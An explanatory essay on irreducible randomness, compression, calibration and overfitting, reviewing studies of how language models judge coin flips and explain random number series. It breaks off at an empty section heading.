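# Can Language Models Recognize Irreducible Randomness and Refuse to Model Noise?

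## What irreducible randomness is and what it means to refuse to model noise

Irreducible randomness is variation in outcomes that an observer cannot predict with any further data or computation available to them. Standard examples are the next flip of a fair coin, when a radioactive atom will decay, and next week's lottery numbers. Statisticians call such variation noise and contrast it with signal, the part of the data that follows some rule. Most real data contain both, so anyone who analyses sales figures, clinical trials or sensor readings has to decide which is which. If they get it wrong, they may dismiss a real effect as noise or report an effect that doesn't exist.

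People now hand much of this work to language models, which are trained to predict text but can also write code, analyse tables and give forecasts. A user can paste in a column of numbers and ask for the rule behind it, or ask which way a coin will land. Sometimes there is no rule. Experiments can test how well language models handle that case, but the results are hard to interpret without first distinguishing several meanings of "random", because something can be random in one sense and not in another.

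### Random processes and random-looking results

The philosopher Antony Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, distinguishes a random process from a random product. A random process involves genuine chance, meaning that some of its possible outcomes have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A random product is a disorderly series of outcomes, whatever produced it. The two usually occur together, but a random process can yield an orderly product. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row once in every 1,024 sets of ten tosses on average, as often as it produces any other particular series of ten, including disorderly ones such as HTTHTHHHTT.

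Eagle also describes a device that rolls two fair dice and records 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. Its output is determined entirely by chance but consists mostly of 0s, with a 1 about every 36 rolls. A process that involves no chance can also produce output that looks random. The digits of pi come from a fixed calculation, yet the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes in *The Quest for Randomness* (American Scientist, 2014) that they seem to pass nearly every statistical test for randomness until somebody recognises them. Anyone who has recognised them can predict every digit that follows.

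This distinction determines which forecast a language model should make from the same sequence of coin flips. If the prompt states that a fair coin produced ten heads, the process is known and the next flip still has even odds. If the prompt contains only the ten heads, the model has to infer the process. Suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads and the rest are fair. Ten heads in a row then raise the probability that the coin is two-headed to about one half, and the probability of another head to about 75%.

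### Kolmogorov complexity

Probability alone cannot explain why ten heads look special, because every exact series of ten flips has the same probability. Laplace answered that orderly series are rare as a class. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently made "orderly" precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and halts. A string of a million zeros has a very small K(x), because a one-line program prints it. For a typical record of a million coin flips, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it. A string x of n bits counts as random in this sense when K(x) is about n.

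The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it matters a great deal for short ones because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* points out, one can always design a language in which a chosen string has a one-symbol program. K(x) is therefore useful for a sequence of a thousand coin flips but not for a sequence of ten.

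Few strings can be compressed by much. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and compressing one by more than c bits requires a program shorter than n − c bits. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1 such programs, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 2^c of the strings compress by more than c bits. That is fewer than 1 in 1,024 for c = 10 and fewer than one in a million for c = 20.

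This makes compression a significance test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if there were no effect, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the shortfall n − K(x) can serve as the test statistic for the hypothesis that x came from fair flips. If the flips are fair, the chance that any program at all shortens the record by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. The program has to include the whole rule, though. Each exception in "Heads on every third flip, except the 9th, the 21st and the 30th" makes the program longer, and a rule with enough exceptions does not shorten the record.

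### Why nobody can certify randomness

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Aaronson's American Scientist article gives a proof modelled on the Berry paradox, which concerns "the first number that can't be described using 12 words or fewer", a phrase that itself describes the number in 12 words. If an n-bit program could compute K(x) for every x, a second program could run it on each string in order and print the first string y for which K(y) is at least 2n. The second program needs only a few more bits than the first to run the loop, so for large enough n it is shorter than 2n bits. Since it prints y, K(y) must be less than 2n, which contradicts the condition that K(y) is at least 2n.

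Anyone can put an upper limit on K(x) by finding a short program that outputs x, and a file compressor such as gzip does a crude version of this. But the search has no point at which to stop, because a shorter program may always turn up later. Proof does not help much either. Chaitin showed in 1974 that every formal system of mathematics has some constant L such that the system cannot prove of any specific string that its complexity exceeds L, even though almost all long strings are more complex than that. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand. A fixed battery of statistical tests also cannot show that a sequence has no short description. For example, the first million-digit sequence in numerical order that passes the battery can be generated by a short program that tests each sequence in turn and stops at the first that passes.

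If we don't know how a sequence was produced, calling it random can only mean that we found no pattern after a certain amount of searching. A language model's report that a column of digits has no pattern is therefore only as reliable as the search for one.

### Pseudorandomness and the observer

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short seed of k random bits into a much longer output. The cryptographic definition requires that no efficient test can distinguish this output from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. Equivalently, no efficient program can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. Whether such generators exist depends on an unproven assumption in complexity theory that modern cryptography relies on.

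The generator's output has a very low K(x), because the generator and its seed together make a short program that produces it. Someone who has the seed can predict every bit, but anyone without it can do no better than treat the bits as fair coin flips, so whether the sequence is predictable depends on what the observer knows.

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can learn to predict some weaker pseudorandom generators. A linear congruential generator multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers learned to continue such sequences for moduli up to 2^32, even when the two constants had not appeared in training. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) tested permuted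 congruential generators, which also shift, mix and rotate the bits of the internal state before output. Networks with up to about 50 million parameters needed roughly √m/2 previous numbers to predict the next one with over 90% accuracy, or 128 numbers for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. For a simpler variant that output a single bit of the state at each step, accuracy reached 95% by the 256th bit, compared with 50% for guessing.

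These networks were trained only for this task, and the largest generator had 22 bits of internal state. The default generator in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, has 128. If the square-root law held that far, which nobody has checked, a network would need about 2^63 numbers of context. A general-purpose language model that treats NumPy's output as random is right for all practical purposes, but one that treats a 16-bit generator's output as random has missed a pattern that another observer could find. This is why the definition of irreducible randomness includes what is available to the observer.

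### Splitting data into structure and noise

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is a single number that combines the structure in the data x with the noise. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) traces the idea of measuring the structure separately to Kolmogorov in 1973. The usual tool is a two-part code. The first part describes a model H in L(H) bits. The second part uses that model to describe the data in log2(1/P(x|H)) bits, where P(x|H) is the probability that the model assigns to the data. The best model minimizes the total number of bits.

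Suppose a record of 1,000 coin flips has 700 heads in no particular order. A fair-coin model takes almost no bits to state, but encoding the flips with it takes 1,000 bits. A model with a 70% chance of heads takes about 10 bits more to state, because it has to specify the number of heads, but the flips then take only about 881 bits, for a total of about 891. A model that contains the whole record takes 1,000 bits to state and leaves nothing to encode. The biased-coin model gives the shortest description of the three, by more than 100 bits. The 881 bits used to encode the flips are noise, in the sense that any further rule about their order would take more bits to state than it saved.

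The phrase "refuse to model noise" needs care, because the biased coin is itself a correct model of noise. It is a probability distribution that gives the right odds for every flip. A forecaster should refuse to write rules for the particular order in which the heads fell, which would move some of the 881 bits into the first part.

Classical two-part codes put no limit on how long the model may take to run or how hard it is to find. They would explain a pseudorandom sequence by its generator and seed, which no realistic observer could recover. Finzi and colleagues repair this with a time limit. Let X be a random source of n-bit strings and let T be the number of steps allowed. Among all programs P that can sample from a distribution and evaluate its probabilities within T steps, take the program P* that minimises

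|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E denotes the average over X. The *epiplexity* of X is |P*|, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computation can extract. The *time-bounded entropy* is E[log2 1/P*(X)], the number of bits that still look random to that observer.

For n fair coin flips, the best program is the one for the uniform distribution. Its length is a small constant however large n is, so epiplexity is close to zero and time-bounded entropy is about n bits. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator provably has nearly the same values for any polynomial-time observer. Its time-bounded entropy is at least n − 2 − nε bits and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε, where ε is the negligible advantage of the best efficient test. Shannon entropy ignores limits on computation, so for the same output it is only k bits,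 the length of the seed.

They also measured both quantities on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and a fixed rule determines each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. A language model was given the starting state of a 64-cell row and had to predict its state after 48 updates.

| Source of the data | Structure (epiplexity) | Noise (time-bounded entropy) |
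|---|---|---|
| 0101… repeated | low | low |
| Fair coin flips | low | maximal |
| Strong pseudorandom generator | low | nearly maximal |
| Cellular automaton, rule 15 | low | low |
| Cellular automaton, rule 30 | low | high |
| Cellular automaton, rule 54 | high | medium |

The model's error fell quickly and levelled off under rule 15, and kept falling as training went on under rule 54. Under rule 30 it did not fall at all, although any of these rules can be written in eight bits. Whether rule 30 looks like noise depends on the observer and on how many updates ahead it must predict. On a similar task with 8 updates instead of 48, a transformer predicted the result as well as theory permits.

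Natural data sit between these extremes, mostly towards the noisy end, so a learner that behaves well leaves most of the bits unmodeled. Finzi and colleagues found that over 99% of the information in the image dataset CIFAR-5M was random to the networks they trained, largely because exact pixel values are unpredictable. Text contained more structure than images or chess games, but structure was still a tiny fraction of the total.

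### Uncertainty, calibration and overfitting

Forecasting researchers tend to draw the same line between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) comes from chance in the process itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and would shrink if that knowledge became available. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) warn that the line is only clear within a given analysis. Most people treat a coin toss as aleatoric, but an observer who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so for that observer some of the uncertainty is epistemic. They propose counting any uncertainty that an available experiment could reduce as epistemic. This definition is consistent with the pseudorandom generator example and allows a formal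 split of total uncertainty into the two kinds.

Forecasters can express either kind of uncertainty as a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. When no other information helps, the best forecast is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs overall. For a fair coin, the best possible forecast is 50% before each flip, which is perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't predict which side will come up.

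A proper scoring rule makes this exact, because its expected score is best when the forecaster states the true probability. The logarithmic rule, for instance, gives a penalty of log2(1/p) bits when the forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, as in the second part of the two-part code. For a fair coin, a forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 1 bit per flip. A forecast of 90% heads gets 0.15 bits when the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits when it lands tails, an average of 1.74. The unfounded confidence adds an average of 0.74 bits per flip, however the forecaster arrived at it.

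Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in one sample, so that the model predicts poorly on new data. Linear regression can appear to succeed even on pure noise. Suppose a dataset has n rows, an outcome drawn independently from one normal distribution, and k predictors unrelated to the outcome. Regression sets a constant and a weight for each predictor so that the fitted values are as close as possible to the outcome. R-squared is the share of the outcome's variation around its mean that the fitted values account for, and it can be well above zero here even though the predictors carry no information about the outcome.

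When a regression fits pure noise using k unrelated predictors and n rows of data, its expected R-squared is k/(n − 1). Once the mean is subtracted, the outcome is a vector in n − 1 dimensions, and because it is noise, it is equally likely to point in any direction. Each dimension therefore holds, on average, 1/(n − 1) of its squared length. The k predictors span k of those dimensions, and the regression captures all the squared length within them. With 101 rows, 20 predictors would explain an average of 20% of the variance in the noise, and 100 predictors would explain all of it.

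If the predictors are also normally distributed noise, the fitted equation's expected squared error on new rows is 99/79 times the error from simply forecasting the average, or about 25% worse. The two-part code shows the problem even without new rows. An R-squared of 20% shortens the description of the 101 outcomes by about 16 bits, but stating the 20 weights takes about 67 bits, at the conventional half of log2(n) bits each. The standard F-test, which checks whether the predictors as a group do better than noise would, gives a statistic of 1 here, about what noise gives on average. An analyst who skips these checks and reports the 20% as a finding has produced a false positive, a reported effect where none exists. So has an analyst who reports only the one predictor in twenty that can be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

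People make the same error without running a regression. Apophenia is the tendency to see a meaningful pattern in data that have none. Psychological studies cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have repeatedly found that people see patterns in completely random data and also overlook real ones. Since language models learn from text that people wrote, it seems sensible to look for the same fault in them, though it could have a different cause.

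### What refusal can consist of

A good refusal depends on what the user asked for. If the user wants a forecast, the answer is the base rate, and there is a well-known argument that this is a complete answer. Under the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains it, a reasonable person who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should have exactly that much confidence in it. For the coin with 700 heads in 1,000 flips, that means about 70%. An answer of "50%, because coins are random" would ignore the one pattern in the record.

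If the user wants an explanation, the model should say that it found no rule. Nobody can prove that a long sequence is random, so the model should also report which tests it ran, on how much data, and with what results. Another analyst can check a finding such as "These 20 predictors forecast new rows no better than the average does." "The data are random" is a stronger claim, and usually nobody can justify it for data of unknown origin.

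When a user wants a commitment, such as a yes or no, a diagnosis or a trade, whether a model should decline depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds 75%, and no guess about a fair coin flip can reach that. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to systems that decline whenever total uncertainty is high, because some of that uncertainty would disappear if the system asked the user a question or looked something up. Their objection is reasonable for epistemic uncertainty. When the uncertainty is aleatoric for everyone involved, no question will help, and the model can only give the odds or decline.

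All three answers can also be wrong. When a user pastes in enough output from a small congruential generator to recover its rule, the model should give the rule if it can find it. A model that called every sequence random would get a perfect score on coin flips, so a test containing only noise cannot show whether a model can distinguish noise from structure.

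## Judging and explaining sequences that may be random

Whether a sequence looks random depends on what else could have produced it. Cognitive scientists therefore treat the judgment as a comparison between two hypotheses, a random source and a non-random one. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, brought this approach to language models. Following Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum's work on human perception, they define the randomness of a sequence x as

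log P(x | random) − log P(x | non-random).

The score is positive when a random source makes x more probable than the non-random alternatives do. For n flips of a fair coin, P(x | random) is 2^(−n) for every sequence. P(x | non-random) depends on which rules the observer considers and how plausible each one was beforehand. Bigelow and colleagues set it to 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, so a rule's weight halves with each extra bit needed to state it. In base-2 logarithms, the score is then K(x) − n, which is strongly negative for a long sequence that a short program can print.

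To reach a judgment, the observer adds the log of the prior odds to the score. Suppose 99 of 100 coins are fair and the other is a trick coin that strictly alternates, starting with heads. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. A flip that fits the alternation has probability 1 if the coin is the trick one and 1/2 if it is fair, so each fitting flip doubles the odds that it is the trick coin, and any flip that breaks the pattern rules the trick coin out. After six fitting flips, the odds still favour a fair coin by 99 to 64, but after seven they favour the trick coin by 128 to 99, a probability of 56%.

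This only works if the observer had the rule in mind before seeing the flips. Suppose the trick device could follow any of the 128 possible rules for seven flips, all equally likely. Some rule will match whatever comes up, but that rule started with only 1/128 of the trick device's prior probability. Matching all seven flips raises its odds by a factor of 128, which only cancels that out, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. An observer who looks for a rule afterwards, and doesn't lower its prior to account for all the other rules that could have matched, will find one in any sequence.

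Loose patterns take much longer to detect than strict ones. A source that switches sides 60% of the time, rather than a fair coin's 50%, supplies an average of only 0.029 bits of evidence per flip. Overturning odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a fair coin takes 6.6 bits, or about 230 flips. With fewer flips, "probably a fair coin" is usually still the most reasonable answer, even though the source is not a fair coin.

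### How people judge coin flips

Most people think TTHTHHTH looks more random than HTTTTTTT. On the likelihood-ratio account, this preference is not a mistake, because a short rule ("one head, then all tails") produces HTTTTTTT, while few short rules produce TTHTHHTH.

People expect random sequences to switch more often than they do. TTHTHHTH changes sides five times in seven opportunities, while a fair coin averages 3.5. Bigelow and colleagues cite many experiments in which people rated sequences with too much alternation as more random than real coin flips, and sequences with long streaks as less random. They call this bias the gambler's fallacy, though the name more often refers to the matching error in prediction, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. Under any reasonable prior about ordinary coins, a run of heads either leaves the odds even or favours another head, as with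 the possibly two-headed coin in the previous section.

Psychologists disagree about what people compute when they make these judgments. In *auto-psych* (2026), AI agents proposed theories, ran experiments on people and compared how well the theories fit the data. The best-fitting model overall measured how far a sequence's share of heads and rate of alternation were from those of a typical random sequence, without comparing hypotheses. But one repetition of the whole procedure ended with a variant of the Bayesian account that added a penalty for sequences whose share of heads is too close to one half. The winning models made similar predictions, so the likelihood ratio is better treated as a standard for what a judge should do than as an established description of what people do.

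### GPT-3.5 and the coin

Bigelow and colleagues gave OpenAI's models two tasks. In the generation task, they asked each model for 1,000 random samples from a weighted coin, stating the chances of heads and tails and supplying one flip to fix the format. They collected 200 sequences from each model at each of 13 settings of the coin and kept the first 50 flips of each sequence. In the judgment task, they showed the model a series of flips and asked whether it came from a random process with no pattern or from a non-random algorithm. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer.

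In the generation task, the version of GPT-3.5 called text-davinci-003 roughly matched the requested share of tails, but its sequences varied too little from one to the next and avoided long runs. A simple formula, the window-average model, reproduces part of this behaviour. If p is the requested probability of tails, the next flip is tails with probability

2p − (share of tails in the last w flips),

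cut off at 0 and 1. It is the gambler's fallacy written as an equation, and it draws on a theory that people misjudge randomness because they can only hold a short stretch of outcomes in memory. The best match to GPT-3.5 used a window of five. With a fair coin and four tails in the last five flips, the formula gives tails a 20% chance. After five tails in a row it gives zero, so a run of six can never happen. A real fair coin produces a run of six or more in about 54% of 50-flip records.

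Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, compared six models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with earlier human data. They asked each model for 20 coin flips and analysed the sequences in windows of eight. People switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, or 4.2 times per window. Most of the models averaged around 5 switches, even at higher sampling temperatures, and more than 94% of their sequences began with heads. The excess alternation also appeared when the prompt described random walks, bitstrings or the assignment of patients to treatment and control groups.

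Two of Van Koevering and Kleinberg's checks make it doubtful that these models hold an exaggerated version of the human belief about chance. In six text collections that they searched, an H was followed by another H 62% to 81% of the time, mostly in computer code, so the models did not copy alternation from literal strings of H and T. The bias also depended on spacing. Llama 3 switched sides 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters, but 38% of the time, less often than a fair coin, when it ran them together. A bias that came from a fixed belief about coins should not reverse when the spaces disappear, so how models produce flips is weak evidence of how they would judge them.

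In the judgment task, Bigelow and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 nine repeating patterns, such as alternating heads and tails, at increasing lengths. The model put high probability on "random" while a sequence was short, then switched within a few flips to high confidence in "non-random". The length at which it switched differed between patterns. The open model Tulu 2 70B behaved similarly.

GPT-3.5 passed in the sense that it switched, as the likelihood-ratio account predicts. But every one of these sequences had a pattern, so the experiment measured how much data the model needed to notice a rule. It did not measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real coin-flip records that the model would have called non-random.

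### Averaging over hypotheses or picking one

Bigelow and colleagues were mainly interested in how sharp the switch was. A model that adapts to the examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters, can treat competing hypotheses in two ways. In Bayesian model averaging, it averages the hypotheses' forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. In Bayesian model selection, it forecasts as if the most probable hypothesis were true. The table applies both to the trick device above.

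| Fitting flips so far | Probability of the trick | Forecast that the next flip fits: averaging | Forecast that the next flip fits: selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 50% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 78.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 95.6% | 100% |

Unlike selection, averaging is calibrated by construction if the prior is right. After the seventh flip, selection predicts with certainty that the next flip will fit the pattern, although there is still a 44% chance that the coin is fair and so a 22% chance that the next flip will break the pattern. If that happens, the penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule is infinite. A model that works by selection would be too slow to use weak evidence for a rule and then far too sure of the rule once it had switched.

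A further experiment provides evidence that GPT-3.5 behaves this way. In it, a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, continued repeats of patterns such as heads–tails–tails. Bigelow and colleagues added up the probability that the model gave to six-flip continuations that kept to the pattern, which make up only 3 of the 64 possible continuations. The total stayed low for short prompts, then rose steeply and levelled off near 100%. For text-davinci-003, the total rose more smoothly on longer patterns and stopped short of 100%. Because even the steep curves were not vertical, the researchers also described an intermediate case, which raises each hypothesis's probability to a power before averaging. A power of 1 gives plain averaging, and very large powers give selection.

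A vertical step in the curve would settle whether the model selects one rule or averages over several, but an S-shaped curve doesn't, because averaging produces one too. In the table, the probability of the trick climbs from 7.5% to 91.2% over seven flips without any selection. An S-shaped curve supports selection only if it is steeper than Bayes' rule would make it. That depends on the prior and the set of rules being considered, and nobody can determine either by looking at a language model. The steepness suggests selection, but it doesn't show that the model was overconfident, because the pattern was real by the time the model committed to it.

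### Tests on later models

Most evidence on newer models comes from tasks that only resemble randomness judgment. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists "randomness misperception", including the gambler's fallacy, among 11 categories of bias. But for the family of biases that contains it, the paper uses a dataset about comparing pairs of chatbot answers, which has no items on randomness. Its scores for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 therefore do not show how well these models judge randomness.

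*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six models on a simulated slot machine with independent outcomes. Some outputs explained a losing streak by saying the machine was running cold, or concluded from a few spins that small bets work better. The models differed more from one another in this kind of language than in talk of winning back losses. These figures come from a keyword scan, which is imprecise because an output that denies that a streak matters also contains the word "streak".

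*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* reports an experiment on the most recent models. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted three tasks from psychology and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and to 100 people per task. In the first task, the participant reads 39 statements about two animal communities and then chooses which community to take a teammate from. The larger community has 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so the proportion of good deeds is the same in both. The second task uses the same design with good and bad news about two companies and asks for an investment. The third describes suggestive coincidences, such as a surge in emails before a promotion decision, and asks how strongly the events are connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is labelled "uncertain".

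| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company | Rated connection (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues take 50% as the correct rate in the first two tasks and interpret anything significantly lower as an illusory link between the larger group and good behaviour. But although the proportion of good deeds is the same in both communities, the larger one provides more evidence. An observer who gives every possible rate of good deeds the same prior probability should estimate 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller one. The difference is tiny, but someone who wants the better bet should choose the larger community every time. On that reading, GPT-5.2 was closer to the right answer than the human participants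 were.

In a control experiment, Mai and colleagues gave the larger community a slightly worse record, with 16 good deeds to 8 bad against the smaller community's 9 to 4. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31% of the time. This result is harder to justify, though not impossible. With the same open-minded prior, the smaller community is now the better bet, but with a prior worth six imaginary deeds, three good and three bad, the larger one is narrowly ahead again. The models could take proportions into account, since they usually preferred the group with the better record when both had the same number of statements.

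The ratings of coincidences are the clearest sign of a fault. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, 6.98 when records directly confirmed the connection, and 6.24, almost as high, in the ambiguous version. It is reasonable to rate a suggestive coincidence above 4, as people did, but not nearly as high as documented proof. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average rating, but it was still 11% above the human average.

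All three tasks required an answer, and Mai and colleagues discarded non-committal replies to the choice tasks. This is normal practice when comparing models with human participants, but it excludes the replies that matter most here, such as "The evidence does not favour either group."

### Explaining number series

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, tested how models respond when asked for the rule behind numbers that have none. The title comes from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that human understanding tends to suppose more order in the world than it finds. They prepared 724 integer series in eight categories and showed the first five terms of each to GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, and three models trained to reason at length before answering (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They asked each model to explain "the regularity" in one sentence without listing all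 the numbers.

They chose five terms because a rule that fits is too easy to find with four or fewer, and the disorder of a random series becomes more obvious with six or more.

OpenAI's o3 graded all 3,620 answers. The grading prompt included the rule that had generated the series and listed four possible verdicts: the intended rule, a different rule that also fits, an incorrect explanation, or a statement that the series is random. An answer counted as a success if it gave either kind of fitting rule or, for the last five categories in the table, if it said the series was random.

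| Category | Number of series | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 100% |
| Geometric | 81 | 3, −6, 12, −24, 48 | 98.8% |
| Steadily growing differences | 100 | 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 85.4% |
| Arithmetic, one term off by 1 | 81 | 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 41.7% |
| Geometric, one term off by 1 | 81 | 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 | 34.1% |
| Growing differences, one term off by 1 | 100 | 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 | 41.8% |
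| Random but increasing | 100 | 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | 35.4% |
| Random | 100 | 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | 26.8% |

On the random series, o3 scored highest at 52%, and Llama 3.3 scored 0%. The reasoning models beat the other two in every category that lacked a clean rule, but they still gave incorrect explanations for about half or more of the random series.

Many of the invented rules fail after a step or two. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, GPT-4.1's rule was to alternate between adding 31 and subtracting 24, which gives 2, 33, 9 and then 40 instead of 25. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each term and then alternately adding and subtracting 29, which gives 54, 74 and then 18 instead of 24. o3 and o4-mini also based explanations on atomic numbers, football players, piano keys, tarot cards, the Bible and telephone country codes.

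Some invented rules do fit. Gemini's rule for 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 takes 2 and 33 as given and then squares 3, 5 and 7, "adding two if n is odd and five or greater", where n is the position in the series. The rule reproduces all five numbers, but its last clause serves only to turn 49 into 51. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 noticed that the terms in odd positions fall by 27 each time, and described those in even positions as rising by 24. This rule is neater, but the numbers came from the same random generator.

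### What the number-series test can support

The obvious objection is that asking for "the regularity" implies that there is one, and puzzles of this form nearly always have a solution. A rule can also always be found, because exactly one polynomial of degree four or less passes through any five numbers in order. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, it gives −68 as the next term. That is a poor forecast for a generator that only produces numbers from 1 to 99, but forecasting was not part of the task.

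A rule is good evidence of a pattern only if stating it takes fewer bits than listing the numbers. Listing five integers between 1 and 99 takes about 33 bits. An arithmetic series in this test takes about 6, because there are only 81 of them, so the rule saves 27 bits and is almost certainly real. The polynomial needs five coefficients to reproduce five numbers, so it saves nothing. The rule that o3 found for 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 needs four numbers (two starting points and two steps) to reproduce five. It saves less than 7 bits, and specifying which of the many possible kinds of rule applies would use those up. About one random triple in 200 is evenly spaced, so a solver that tries enough kinds of rule will keep finding coincidences like this one.

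By this standard the success rates are too high, since they count contrived rules that merely fit as full successes. Ishikawa and colleagues accepted descriptions that did not reproduce the series, as long as they contradicted none of the terms. In their trial of the grading, they accepted "adding an amount from a repeating four-step cycle" as an explanation of five numbers. Five numbers have only four gaps, so this description fits any five numbers.

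The lenient standard makes the failures more serious. The models could have passed with a polynomial, a contrived rule or a vague one, but o3 still judged about 73% of their explanations of random series to be wrong. Models can be excused for answering a leading question with a far-fetched rule, but not with one that contradicts the numbers in the prompt.

Ishikawa and colleagues ran a second version of the prompt, in which they added that a model could answer that the series was random if it found no significant regularity. The results for the 100 random series changed greatly.

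| Model | Success, original prompt | Answered "random", original prompt | Success, "random" allowed | Answered "random", "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 28% | 94% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 14% | 97% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 17% | 30% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 86% | 86% |
| Average | 26.8% | 12.8% | 78.0% | 75.8% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt that allowed models to call a series random took Llama 3.3 from never doing so for random series to doing so 86% of the time. For four of the five models, the low scores under the original prompt therefore mostly reflect a reluctance to reject the question, since the models could recognize that the series had no obvious pattern. Gemini was the exception and kept inventing rules even with the added sentence.

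Permission to answer "random" did no harm on clean series, where average success stayed the same or rose slightly in all three categories. It did lead to worse answers on series with one altered term, but the scores don't reflect this. For growing differences with one term off by 1, o4-mini answered "random" 59% of the time, up from zero, and each of those answers was wrongly counted as a success. Such a series has plenty of structure, since the rule takes about 10 bits to state and the exception about 3 more, compared with roughly 33 bits for listing the numbers. A good answer for 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 gives the rule and points out the term that breaks it. The second prompt led the model to discard the rule in cases where it had previously ignored the exception.

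For that reason, the second prompt isn't neutral either. It still begins by asking for the regularity, then suggests a specific alternative to giving one. A neutral prompt would ask whether there is a rule, as Bigelow and colleagues' judgment prompt did for coin flips, and the test would include random and patterned series in known proportions. The test could also withhold a sixth term and ask the model to predict it, since a contrived rule that fits five terms would usually fail on the sixth.

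Under the original prompt, o3 described 28 of the 100 random series as random and gave rules for at most 72. As grader, it rejected 48 of those rules. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that the model produced false patterns even where it recognised them as false. But the grading took place in a separate conversation, and the grading prompt revealed how the series had been made. The result therefore shows that o3 could detect the errors when asked to check, but not that it had detected them while writing the answer. Even so, a check that o3 was able to perform would have caught most of its bad rules.

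Using a model as the grader adds uncertainty. Ishikawa and colleagues first compared o3's verdicts with their own on 21 explanations drawn from four series, and 17 matched. Three of the four mismatches were between the two kinds of acceptable answer, so they don't affect the success rate. In the fourth, o3 wrongly rejected a rule that produces 1, 3, 34, 1 by cycling through three Fibonacci numbers. One serious error in 21 is reassuring, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate as high as 20%. Errors on that scale could change the ranking of the three reasoning models, but they could not explain the gap between 0% and 86% that a change of prompt produced in Llama 3.3.

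All five models date from April 2025 or earlier. Mai and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 suggest that a later model can still read too much into a coincidence. But those results come from stories and forced choices, so they cannot show whether GPT-5.2 would still invent a rule for five random integers.

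## Producing random outcomes on request

People also ask language models to make random choices. A teacher may want the correct answers in a quiz spread evenly over options A to D, and a researcher may want a thousand simulated survey respondents whose answers vary as much as real people's do. A model succeeds if, over many requests, each option comes up as often as it should and earlier choices don't help predict the next one, so no single reply is right or wrong on its own.

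### From a request to an answer

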